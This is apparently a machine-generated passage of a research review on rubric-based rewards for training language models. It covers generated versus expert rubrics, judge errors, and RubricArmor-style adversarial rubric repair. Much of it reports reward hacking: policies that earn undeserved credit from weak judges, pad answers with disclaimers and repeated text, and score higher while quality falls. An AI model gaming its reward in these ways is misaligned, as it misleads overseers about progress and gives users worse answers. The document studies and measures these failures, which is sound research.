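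The generated rubric treats "all the cases" as mandatory. It also requires a particular software library, JSqlParser, and a particular way of organizing the code, neither of which the user mentioned. The two rubrics lead to opposite verdicts:

| Answer | Human rubric | Generated rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Converts some queries but claims to handle all of them | Rejects it as misleading | Accepts it |
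| Says that handling every case is infeasible and proposes a subset | Accepts it | Rejects it as incomplete |

If the generated rubric were the reward, a policy would get a higher reward for making the false claim than for admitting the limit. The generator turned the user's words into requirements without checking whether anyone could meet them. An honest sample answer or reference answer might have led it to include the missing criterion.

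Another of the paper's examples is more debatable. A user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the rate and not calculate with a guessed one, while the generated rubric accepts an answer that assumes 3%. Many users would probably most like an answer that labeled 3% as an example and then asked for the real rate, but that answer would also fail the human rubric.

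Judges also made mistakes with the human rubrics. In one case, the rubric required a complete replacement for a program's function for placing planets. The judge noted that the second answer didn't provide one, then chose it anyway for its better explanation. In another, the user wanted a screenplay about a real NFL quarterback. The judge found that neither answer met the requirement about the quarterback, and chose the one that satisfied four of the five criteria. When two answers about hydration both met every criterion, the judge made up another to break the tie.

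These mistakes also include the SQL prompt, where the judge wrongly preferred an answer whose code compiled but left the conversion itself as comments. If this is the same answer that the researchers praise elsewhere for its honesty, the example is less clear than it first seems, because the answer wasn't much use to the user.

### Counting matches

*RubricBench* also measured how many of the human criteria the generated rubrics contained. It compared five methods, including Cook and colleagues' TICK and a prompt based on *OpenRubrics*. A language model counted two criteria as a match only if they would accept and reject essentially the same answers.

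| Method | Criteria per prompt | Human criteria with a match (%) | Generated criteria without a match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4 | 54.1 |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3 | 74.1 |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4 | 76.2 |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8 | 68.7 |
| OpenRubrics | 15.4 | 47.5 | 72.6 |

CheckEval found the most human criteria, perhaps because it starts from general criteria that people chose. Even so, it missed almost half of them.

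The last column is harder to interpret. The researchers call these criteria hallucinations, but a criterion can be valid even if the annotators left it out. The longer lists also make a high figure almost inevitable. If a human rubric has five criteria, a generated one with 15 could match all five and still have ten unmatched, or 67%. List length doesn't explain RocketEval's result, though, since its lists were about as short as the human ones.

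A separate analysis suggests that most of the unmatched criteria were not invented. Claude 4.5 Haiku rated 574 human criteria and 732 generated ones from 1 to 5 on how necessary they were to what the user wanted. The averages were close, at 3.83 for the human criteria and 3.68 for the generated ones. Haiku gave the lowest rating, for irrelevant or invented requirements, to 10.1% of the human criteria and 17.9% of the generated ones. Generated criteria were also more often strict about something unnecessary, like the requirement to use JSqlParser. Haiku's judgments of what matters may resemble those of other models, so it could have rated the generated criteria too highly.

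The measured overlap between generated and expert rubrics depends heavily on what counts as a match. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (October 2026) reports overlap scores of around 0.5 out of 1 between generated rubrics and physicians' rubrics. Scores for the same rubrics fell to as low as 0.1 when a match required one criterion to logically imply the other.

Another approach is to check whether two rubrics rank the same answers in the same order, regardless of how the rubrics are worded. *GenRubric* did this for 700 questions about health, finance, law and research. The rankings from Qwen3.5-397B's rubrics had an average correlation of only 0.29 with those from expert rubrics, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

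### Editing an answer to pass

Neither overlap nor correlation directly shows what happens when a model tries to satisfy a generated rubric. Interventional Transfer tests this by changing the answer. A model writes an answer, then edits it as little as possible so that it meets every criterion in one rubric, the *target*. A judge grades both versions with the other rubric, and the researchers calculate

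transfer = (criteria met after the edit − criteria met before) / criteria not met before

All three numbers refer to the rubric that the edit did not target. Suppose a physician's rubric has ten criteria and the original answer meets six. If the answer meets seven after the model edits it to pass a generated rubric, the transfer is 1/4, or 25%. An edit that gained two criteria and lost one would have the same transfer.

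The model can also edit the answer to fail every criterion in the target rubric. Transfer is then the net number of criteria lost on the other rubric, divided by the number the answer originally met. If the answer met six of those criteria before the edit and two after, transfer would be 4/6, or 67%. The researchers sum both counts over all prompts before dividing.

The researchers used 105 HealthBench conversations and answers from GPT-5.6-Terra. Opus-5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B each wrote rubrics from the prompts alone. The researchers restated negative criteria as positive ones and ignored the weights, so the results concern only what the criteria cover.

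| Edit | Effect on the other rubric |
|---|---|
| Pass the generated rubric | Gains 11% of the missed expert criteria with Opus-5's rubrics; no significant gain with the other two |
| Fail the generated rubric | Loses 55–70% of the expert criteria it had met |
| Pass the expert rubric | Significant gain only on Qwen3.8-27B's rubrics |
| Fail the expert rubric | Loses 40–65% of the generated criteria it had met |

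The first row is closest to training, in which the policy learns to satisfy generated criteria. Even with the best generator, answers that were changed to satisfy every generated criterion still missed almost nine-tenths of the expert criteria they had originally missed. The researchers conclude that such rubrics are more useful for detecting when answers get worse than for improving them.

Part of the difference comes from the size of the edits. Edits to fail a generated rubric cut answers to 42% of their original length on average, and deleting that much would make an answer fail almost any rubric. But the same pattern appeared when the model edited answers for one generated criterion at a time, and edits to fail a criterion kept 92% of the length. Between 47% and 57% of these smaller edits had no corresponding effect on the expert rubric, compared with 82–87% of edits to pass a criterion.

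A language model rated how similar each generated criterion was to the closest expert one, from 0 to 9. The average was about 4.5 for criteria that the original answer met and 3.5 for those it missed. A strong model's answer probably already covers the obvious points, on which generators and physicians agree. The gap is unfortunate for training, because the generator and the experts agree least on what the model still has to learn.

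### Training on physicians' rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues tested the effect on training directly by training another HealthBench policy using the physicians' rubrics. The table shows its score alongside those of the policies described earlier.

| Reward | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, without a rubric or reference answer | 23.9 |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Generated rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
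| Physicians' rubric | 34.8 |
| Generated rubric, written with a reference answer | 35.9 |

The physicians' rubrics had an advantage because the test also used physicians' criteria, but the policy trained on generated rubrics scored 1.1 points higher when the generator had reference answers. That difference is too small to show that the generated rubrics were better, since two of the paper's scores for apparently identical training differ by more. Still, the result suggests that a model can turn a good answer into a rubric that trains a policy about as well as one written by physicians.

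Rubrics written without reference answers scored lower, at 32.0%, and Gunjal and colleagues conclude from this that expert guidance is crucial. That score is barely above the 31.7% for showing the judge a reference answer and no rubric. So a developer who already has trusted answers gains almost nothing over this simpler method by writing rubrics without looking at them. If there are no trusted answers, the relevant comparison is with 23.9%, and the gain is large. The choice of generator also matters, since GPT-4o's rubrics, also written without reference answers, came within a point of the physicians'.

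Generated rubrics look much better in these results than in those from *RubricBench* and Interventional Transfer. Access to reference answers explains only part of the difference. The generators in those two experiments saw only the prompt, but rubrics written without reference answers also improved the policy.

The *RubricBench* pairs are also unusually hard. During training, many of the differences between a policy's own answers are plain, such as when one answer gives the dose and another doesn't. A rubric that fails on pairs chosen to mislead could still rank most of these answers correctly, so 55% accuracy on *RubricBench* doesn't mean that nearly half of the comparisons during training are wrong.

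The policy's ability probably also matters. Gunjal and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter base model, which was likely to miss points that generators and physicians agree on. GPT-5.6-Terra had less to learn from them. This may not be the whole explanation, because most of the other models whose answers the researchers edited showed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20 were exceptions.

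Training also has broader effects than editing, because an edit adds only what the criteria require, while a policy trained on thousands of rubrics can pick up general habits, such as asking about symptoms or saying when to see a doctor. Gunjal and colleagues tested their policies on new conversations, so the gains had to come from something that carried over. A small model trained on generated rubrics can evidently learn much of what physicians look for. There is far less evidence that such training would improve a leading model by the same standard.

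### Different models, different criteria

Generated rubrics also depend on which model writes them. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) had five models write criteria for four tasks and compared them with the criteria in existing human evaluations. These criteria applied to a whole task, such as summarizing news articles, not a single prompt.

The models usually wrote five or six criteria when they saw only the task description. Averaged over the five models, 91% of the distinct criteria for conversation matched a human one, compared with 87% for following general instructions, 73% for summarizing biomedical papers and 61% for summarizing news. These rates are much higher than in *RubricBench*, where 24–46% of generated criteria had a match. The matching rules differ, but the task also seems easier, because a model can name general qualities such as coherence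 more readily than it can work out that a particular request for Java code is infeasible.

The percentages vary considerably between models. For news summaries, 80% of GPT-4o's criteria matched, compared with 40% of GPT-4o-mini's. Siro and colleagues found that models applied their own criteria fairly consistently but agreed less with one another. Models also had trouble applying human criteria to factual material. Their scores correlated with human scores at 0.8 to 0.9 for conversation and general instructions, about 0.5 for news summaries and below 0.3 for biomedical ones.

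In their survey, Chen and colleagues conclude from this that it is a mistake to generate rubrics once and use them with every model. That goes too far, because Gunjal and colleagues used three different models as the generator, judge and policy, and the policy still improved. The findings of Siro and colleagues support testing a generator and judge together before training more than they support requiring the same model for both.

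### Faults in experts' rubrics

All these comparisons use the human rubric as the standard, but experts also write flawed rubrics. *RIFT*, a 2026 classification of rubric flaws, originally listed eight types. Independent annotators who applied it agreed 87% of the time, which scored 0.64 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) expands the list to nine faults. Experts criticized 85 rubrics in several rounds until no new kinds of fault appeared. The rubrics came from five collections, two written by people and three by models. The table lists the faults with examples, most of them from the paper.

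| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | A summary must be "clear and sufficiently detailed" |
| No way to verify | The totals of 30 invoices must be correct, but the rubric doesn't give the totals |
| Several requirements in one | A single criterion covers clarity, accuracy, completeness and style |
| Missing criteria | The user wants a 200-word email with a subject line, but the rubric checks only tone and grammar |
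| Too rigid | Code must use JSqlParser when any suitable library would do |
| Redundant criteria | Three criteria all reward clear writing |
| Easy to exploit | An answer needs ten advantages and ten disadvantages, relevant or not |
| Wrong objective | A haiku about winter must include academic citations |
| Wrong weights | In a decision memo, the file name earns five points and the recommendation one |

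The generated rubric for the SQL request has at least three of these faults. It is too rigid about the library, it is written as if the task were possible, and it has no criterion for saying that the task is impossible.

Expert rubrics also contain wrong weights. Aich and colleagues examined 60 expert rubrics for professional and programming tasks. For each task, they prompted GPT-5.5 to act as five different specialists, each of whom voted on whether each criterion was essential. In 10 of the 48 rubrics they could score this way, the less essential criteria tended to have larger weights. However, the specialists were simulated, so the experts who wrote the rubrics may have had good reasons for their weights.

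*Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) used five models to look for the original eight faults in HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark with 1,135 criteria written by physicians. A majority of the models judged 55.9% of the criteria too rigid or aimed at the wrong thing, and found a missing criterion in 89.1% of the conversations. If the models are right, many of the generated criteria that physicians didn't write may belong in the rubrics.

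The argument is partly circular, though, because models are judging that physicians left out what models would include. The five models also disagreed widely, calling anywhere from 1.6% to 41.9% of the rubrics easy to exploit. In a separate test by Aich and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 recognized only 18% of expert rubrics as sound when the researchers had added no faults to them.

The evidence is firmer for criteria that combine several requirements. Physicians often wrote criteria that gave full credit for meeting "at least one of the following", or only for meeting "all of the following". Dixit and Hosseini split each of these into separate criteria, divided the points equally, and had the same judge grade the same answers again. Splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 points in the conversations that had them, while splitting the "all" criteria raised scores by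 about 19 points. The ranking of the six models stayed the same.

That stability is less reassuring for training, where the reward has to separate answers to the same prompt. Dixit and Hosseini examined 219 of the "at least one" criteria and found 52 cases where the answer met exactly one of the options and received full credit. A policy trained on these criteria would therefore gain nothing by covering the other options. Whether it should cover them depends on what the physician meant, which we can't tell from the rubric alone.

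## How do models score well on a rubric while their answers get worse?

A policy can raise its rubric score without writing better answers, either by writing text that the judge wrongly accepts as meeting a criterion or by actually meeting more criteria while getting worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate the two.

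Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on rubrics from RubricHub, using about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, they trained one policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with the stronger gpt-oss-120b, keeping everything else the same. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regularly graded the policies' answers to test prompts, using each prompt's rubric. The panel's grades did not affect the reward. If the training judge's score rose and the panel's did not, the policy was probably exploiting the judge.

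### A weak judge and a strong one

Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared several possible judges' verdicts on the starting model's answers with the panel's majority verdicts. The percentages in the table are out of all criteria.

| Judge | Medicine: agrees with panel | Medicine: undeserved credit | Science: agrees with panel | Science: undeserved credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 4.4 | 93.0 | 4.1 |
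| gpt-oss-120b | 92.1 | 4.8 | 92.1 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 10.3 | 75.8 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 37.1 | 67.5 | 31.0 |

In science, about four-fifths of GPT-4o-mini's errors were undeserved credit. These are the errors a policy can profit from.

The researchers also checked the judges against medical and science experts, using about 3,200 verdicts per subject on answers from GPT-4 models. They scored each judge out of 100, weighting passes and fails equally. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, matched them with about 80 in both subjects, while the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. This modest gap of 4 to 6 points on ordinary answers led to very different results in training.

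### Credit for what an answer doesn't do

Mahmoud and colleagues defined an *exploitation rate* to measure how much of a policy's apparent progress came from the judge's mistakes. Every 25 training steps, they listed the criteria that the training judge had started crediting since the previous check. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members reject.

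Suppose the judge newly credits four criteria with weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1. If the whole panel rejects the criterion weighted 3 and one weighted 1, the rate is (3 + 1)/10, or 40%. The measure is conservative because a criterion doesn't count as exploited if even one panel member accepts it.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When the researchers repeated the medical training with larger policies of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

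The policies improved at first. In medicine, the panel's average score for the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge rose from 0.25 to 0.38, then slipped to 0.36, while the training judge's score kept rising. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations, the same policy's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues say the policy lost 25% of its gain, but their published scores give 19%. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still at 31.6% at step 450. The weak judge was useful for the first 200 steps, but its rising scores after that were misleading.

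### Three kinds of mistake

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 undeserved credits from the four training runs. GPT-5.4 read the explanations from the training judge and the panel and described why each mistake happened, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into categories. Because GPT-5.4 was instructed to leave out the subject matter, the examples in this table illustrate the categories and are not cases from the data.

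| Mistake | Share | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks for three warning signs, each with an explanation. The answer lists three and explains none. |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks why a lower dose is safer. The answer only recommends the lower dose. |
| Matching the topic instead of the claim | 29.4% | The criterion asks for the fact that plasma increases more than red blood cells in pregnancy. The answer says that blood volume increases. |

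GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as gpt-oss-120b, but the proportions of each type of mistake were nearly the same for both judges and changed little during training. The stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, therefore seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often, although some of the similarity could come from using the same models to describe and sort every case.

Each judge graded a prompt's whole rubric in one call, but that probably wasn't the main cause here. Pan and colleagues found this method less accurate than grading one criterion at a time, but when Mahmoud and colleagues regraded the medical experts' cases one criterion at a time, agreement with the experts changed by less than 1.5 points.

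*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives an example of a judge wrongly giving credit. A patient asks how often to have checkups after getting a stent, and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it credit for asking.

Fan and Yoon tested how much a judge's verdict depends on the required content, using 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion during training. GPT-5.5 removed everything that could satisfy the criterion and left the general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the edited responses, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead removed general statements and kept the required content, GPT-4o-mini gave credit to 93.1% and GPT-5.4-mini to 95.0%. Some of the original responses probably didn't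 deserve credit either, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the deletion. Still, a policy trained with either judge could evidently earn much of its reward from general statements, which are easier to write than the specific content and fit many more prompts.

### Repeating the experiment with other models

Fan and Yoon also trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with each of these judges. In both runs, the training reward rose while scores from a panel of three stronger models fell. Physicians wrote these rubrics, so the problem isn't limited to criteria written by models.

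Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen3-8B on RubricHub's medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On HealthBench's hardest conversations, the score from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. The decline was much steeper in science, where the stronger judge's score fell by 22 points within 600 steps. By then, the trained model's answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the maximum length. The replication is only partly independent, because the two teams share a researcher and used the same rubrics and weak judge.

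In these experiments, nobody knew in advance which of the judge's weaknesses the policy would find. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted weaknesses. They added 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer had a certain feature, such as self-praise or particular words. They tested four features on two datasets, with Qwen3-4B as the policy.

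In six of the eight settings, the reward including the bonus kept rising while the ordinary score stalled or fell. In the other two, the policy never learned to use the feature. Exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478, and tended to begin sooner when the feature was already more common in good answers, likely because GRPO can only reinforce what the policy already does sometimes. On HealthBench, the policy with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for one trained without any bonus. Because only the bonus differed, this is good evidence that a judge's bias can cause the damage. Real biases are probably harder for a policy to find than a bonus of 0.5.

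### A warning sign from the policy's own probabilities

Having three frontier models grade every criterion throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no judge. Called the *self-internalization gap*, it compares how the policy writes with and without the rubric in its instructions.

For each of 300 test prompts, the policy first writes ten answers with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how probable the policy finds the words of those answers with the rubric and without it:

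gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric

The gap is normally negative, since the rubric makes answers that follow it more probable. Suppose a typical word has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, so the gap is ln 0.40 − ln 0.50, or −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.45, the gap becomes −0.11. A gap closer to zero means that the policy is getting better at writing the answers it would give with the rubric even when it can't see it. If the policy is instead learning phrases that fool the judge, the gap should stop shrinking or widen again.

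In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. The gap reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's score was highest at or near the end of every run, so with the weak judge it did not indicate that training should stop.

The method depends on the policy continuing to write good answers when it sees the rubric, and it did. In medicine, the panel gave answers written with the rubric an average score of 0.75 before training and about 0.8 for most of training. When trained with the weak judge, the policy never scored above 0.38 without the rubric. Showing the original model the criteria raised its score far more than training did, though a real user would have no rubric to show it.

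The gap only measures progress toward answers that fit the rubric, so it can miss a decline in quality that the rubric doesn't capture. With the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the end of training. By then, however, the same three frontier models rated the medical policy's answers worse than the original model's when they graded without the rubric.

### Better by the rubric, worse overall

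A more accurate judge can't prevent this second failure. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the original model and the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

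| Quality | Original model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved, and the average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. All three models on the panel rated the trained policy lower overall, so the result doesn't depend on a single model's ratings.

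The two failures can occur together. In GPT-5.4's ratings of all four policies, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points. The strong judge therefore prevented much of the decline, but even the science policy trained with it won only 37.6% of its comparisons with the original model.

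*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), from KAIST and Carnegie Mellon University, found an even larger effect with the same starting model and rubrics but a different training judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The medical policy met more of the rubric according to GPT-5.4, but won only 3.1% of comparisons with the original model when GPT-5.4 graded without the rubric. Its answers grew from about 2,400 characters to 9,200. The win rate in science was 38.6%, close to Mahmoud and colleagues' result.

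In one of their examples of this extra text, a user asks whether allergies cause coughing and which medicine would help. The trained policy gives a reasonable answer, signs off with "Stay well! Qwen", and then starts again, recommending the same three allergy drugs four times before it reaches the length limit. In a physics problem, the policy correctly calculates that the work done by a force is 2π, which completes the solution. It then makes the answer worse by adding a "verification" step that wrongly treats the force as conservative, which would make the work zero, and tries to explain away the contradiction.

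### More to include than to avoid

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that models score well while their answers get worse because rubrics mostly list things to include. They used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical rubrics. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria about errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%, and the rest fit neither group.

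During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, where the share met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. A policy can add that advice to almost any medical answer, regardless of the question.

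A generator writes so many presence criteria because a good answer has a limited number of important points, and a reference answer or a few sample answers will contain most of them. The generator can't list every possible false, irrelevant or misleading statement, and it can't know which ones a policy will write months later. A general criterion such as "contains no errors" would leave the judge to find them without help.

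On the rubric for the sodium bicarbonate question, an answer that meets every criterion except mentioning the risks of overcorrection earns 4.4/5.3, or 0.83. Suppose the policy adds a page about acidosis that mentions those risks once and also makes several false claims. If the false claims don't conflict with anything in the rubric, the reward rises to 1.00, and training favors the longer answer.

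The evidence that this imbalance caused the decline is only correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues followed 200 prompts through training and compared each prompt only with itself at other stages, because hard prompts tend to have both low rubric scores and many errors. When the policy met more presence criteria for a prompt, its answer tended to have more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). But the correlation with the *share* of claims that were incorrect was almost exactly zero. This suggests that the longer answers had more errors mainly because they made more claims, not because each claim was more likely to be wrong.

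An experiment at Peking University and Xiaomi supports this reading. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with rubrics that listed only points to cover. The policy's coverage score rose from 0.459 to 0.546, and its answers grew from 16 factual claims to 36. The share of answers with no unsupported claims fell from 21.4% to 9.7%, but the added length alone could explain that drop. If each claim had an independent 90.8% chance of being supported, about 21% of answers with 16 claims would have no unsupported ones, compared with only 3% of answers with 36, which is lower than the actual 9.7%. This calculation is rough because claims in the same answer aren't independent. Whatever the cause, a reader who relies on the whole answer is more likely to meet an unsupported claim after training.

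Ryu and colleagues tested the role of the weights more directly by giving absence criteria larger weights, but their medical policy's win rate against the original model rose only from 3.1% to 8.5%. Adding two general criteria instead, one against unnecessary content and one against factual errors, raised it only to 4.3%. A reward that checked every sentence for these faults worked far better. So the imbalance in weights can't be the whole explanation. A larger weight on an absence criterion doesn't penalize a fault that no criterion mentions, and a single yes/no verdict on a long answer doesn't identify which sentences the policy should leave out.

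In *QUBRIC* (2026), one policy's answers grew 56% longer and used more than twice as much hedging language. Its pass rate on criteria for what an answer must not do fell by 30 points, even though these criteria had similar weights to those that rewarded more reasoning. Longer answers aren't inevitable, since *Health-SCORE*'s training, which penalized invented details, made answers shorter.

### Would people also prefer the original answers?

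The finding that training made answers worse overall depends on how the graders define quality. Mahmoud and colleagues call their second comparison "rubric-free", but the panel rated five fixed qualities, including conciseness, before giving an overall score. The panel also had instructions to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it directly penalizes what the policy had learned to do.

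Changing the instructions for comparing answers can reverse the result. Ryu and colleagues trained another policy with added criteria about precision. It won 20.7% of medical comparisons with the original model under Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions, but 88.6% under instructions from an earlier paper by four members of Mahmoud's team. Ryu and colleagues did not publish results under the earlier paper's instructions for the policy trained in the standard way, which would have been the most useful comparison.

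The size of the decline also depends on the test prompts. On HealthBench, the panel's majority preferred the original model to Mahmoud and colleagues' strong-judge policy in only 57% of the comparisons without ties, and the average overall rating fell by just 0.24 points. The researchers suggest that this fits HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which absence criteria have 22.5% of the weight. But they trained the policy on RubricHub, and the panel rated these answers without any rubric, so the balance of HealthBench's rubrics can't explain the smaller decline. A more likely reason is that the policy's answers grew by only about 70% on these prompts, while they nearly tripled in length on the RubricHub prompts.

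The extra content seems to help on some tasks. The Qwen3-4B policy that made more unsupported claims also improved at creative writing, where GPT-4.1 preferred its answers to a fixed comparison model's 37.6% of the time, up from 20.8% before training. Unsupported claims matter less in a story, but GPT-4.1 may also favor longer answers.

None of these studies asked people to compare answers from the original and trained models. The experts who checked Mahmoud and colleagues' judges graded individual criteria on answers from other models. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each policy only once, as did Fan and Yoon, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between training runs.

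The closest human evidence comes from an earlier project at Meta that trained a model to write scientific research plans. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used a copy of the starting model as the judge and penalized any plan longer than 750 words. Around step 120, a stronger judge's scores began to diverge from the training judge's. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, so the researchers used the model from step 100.

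Twenty-five machine learning experts then compared the trained policy's plans with the original model's for 100 research goals. They preferred the trained policy's plans 70% of the time overall and 77% for meeting the stated requirements. But they chose its plans only 43.7% of the time for being clear to carry out and 36.4% for being feasible, a criterion that counted unnecessary steps and complexity against a plan. Even with a length limit and early stopping, the policy improved most on the rubrics' criteria and became worse at keeping plans simple.

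## Can rubrics be repaired before or during training?

Developers can look for weaknesses in a rubric before training, or fix them during training as the policy's answers reveal them. Both approaches have produced better policies than unrepaired rubrics, usually by a few points. It is less clear that they prevent the late decline Mahmoud and colleagues found. In the clearest test, the remedy slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

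### Why mistakes about the best answers matter most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, worked out which of a reward's mistakes do the most harm. Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If β is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result of training is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

Suppose β is 0.1 and the starting model's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Before training, 10% of its answers earn more than 0.9. After training, about 63% do, and fewer than 1% earn less than 0.5.

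Mistakes about poor answers therefore hardly matter. Suppose we measure an answer's quality by the share of the starting model's answers it beats, so the average is 0.50 before training. Training with a reward that ranks every answer correctly raises the average to 0.90. The average still reaches 0.90 if the reward reverses the order of the worse half of answers, but only 0.60 if it reverses the order of the better half.

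A rubric often can't rank the best answers because several of them meet every criterion and tie. Zhang and colleagues therefore collect answers from models stronger than the policy and score them with the current rubric. GPT-4.1 compares the two highest-scoring answers, identifies what separates them, and revises the rubric to reflect the difference. The process repeats with the new rubric.

They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on rubrics from different versions of this process. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each trained model won against Qwen3-8B, a post-trained model of the same size.

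| Rubric | General | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3 | 21.7 | 37.2 |
| Revised with one pair of good answers | 33.5 | 22.4 | 39.1 |
| Revised with one pair of great answers | 36.8 | 26.5 | 42.2 |
| Revised with four pairs of great, varied answers | 39.7 | 34.4 | 49.6 |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and chose the winners. The researchers used the same model for both to test how well a rubric conveys one judge's preferences, so the gains might not be the same with another judge. On tests that use experts' criteria, scores rose from 30.0% to 35.1% in health and from 26.9% to 30.2% in finance.

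This method isn't enough to prevent reward hacking. Li and colleagues used a similar step to build RubricHub, and policies trained on RubricHub still learned to pad their answers. Two excellent answers from strong models probably contain few of the mistakes that a small policy will make, so comparing them won't produce criteria against those mistakes.

### Writing bad answers that pass

The most harmful mistake a rubric can make about top answers is to give a bad one full marks. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, search for such answers before training. Their system, RubricArmor, came out in October 2026. One of their examples is an answer about the capital of France, and a round of the process goes like this:

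1. A model writes a rubric from the prompt. It checks only that the answer names Paris.
2. An attacker model writes an answer that should pass the rubric but fail the user, and describes what is wrong with it. The answer correctly names Paris but places it in Asia.
3. The judge grades the answer, which earns full marks.
4. A model that can't see the rubric or the score confirms that the error is real and does substantial harm.
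5. A repair model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch this error and similar ones. Here it adds the missing factual check.
6. The judge grades the answer again. RubricArmor keeps the new rubric only if the answer now fails a criterion and a reviewing model agrees that the valid criteria are intact.

The attacker then tries to beat the new rubric. The process ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change.

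The repair depends heavily on how broadly the repair model words its criteria. If the new criterion mentions only the continent, an answer that puts Paris on the Danube will still pass. The same language model also plays every role except the judge, so if it has learned something false, it is unlikely to detect that error in an answer.

Yang and colleagues tested RubricArmor on nine sets of answer pairs with known preferences. Its rubrics identified the better answer 77.09% of the time, compared with 73.97% for *Chasing the Tail*, the best competing method, and 70.11% for rubrics written directly from the prompt. The rubrics barely grew, from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on JudgeBench, so the gain didn't come from longer lists.

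Having the attacker write out a deliberately bad answer was important. Accuracy was 71.69% when the attacker only described possible defects, and 72.80% when it wrote answers that passed the rubric but weren't deliberately bad. The size of the gain also depended on the generator. On JudgeBench, RubricArmor raised accuracy from 62.1% to 73.6% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, but only from 85.4% to 86.3% with GLM-5.1.

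The researchers then generated rubrics for 2,000 prompts from real conversations and trained three small policies with GRPO. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval.
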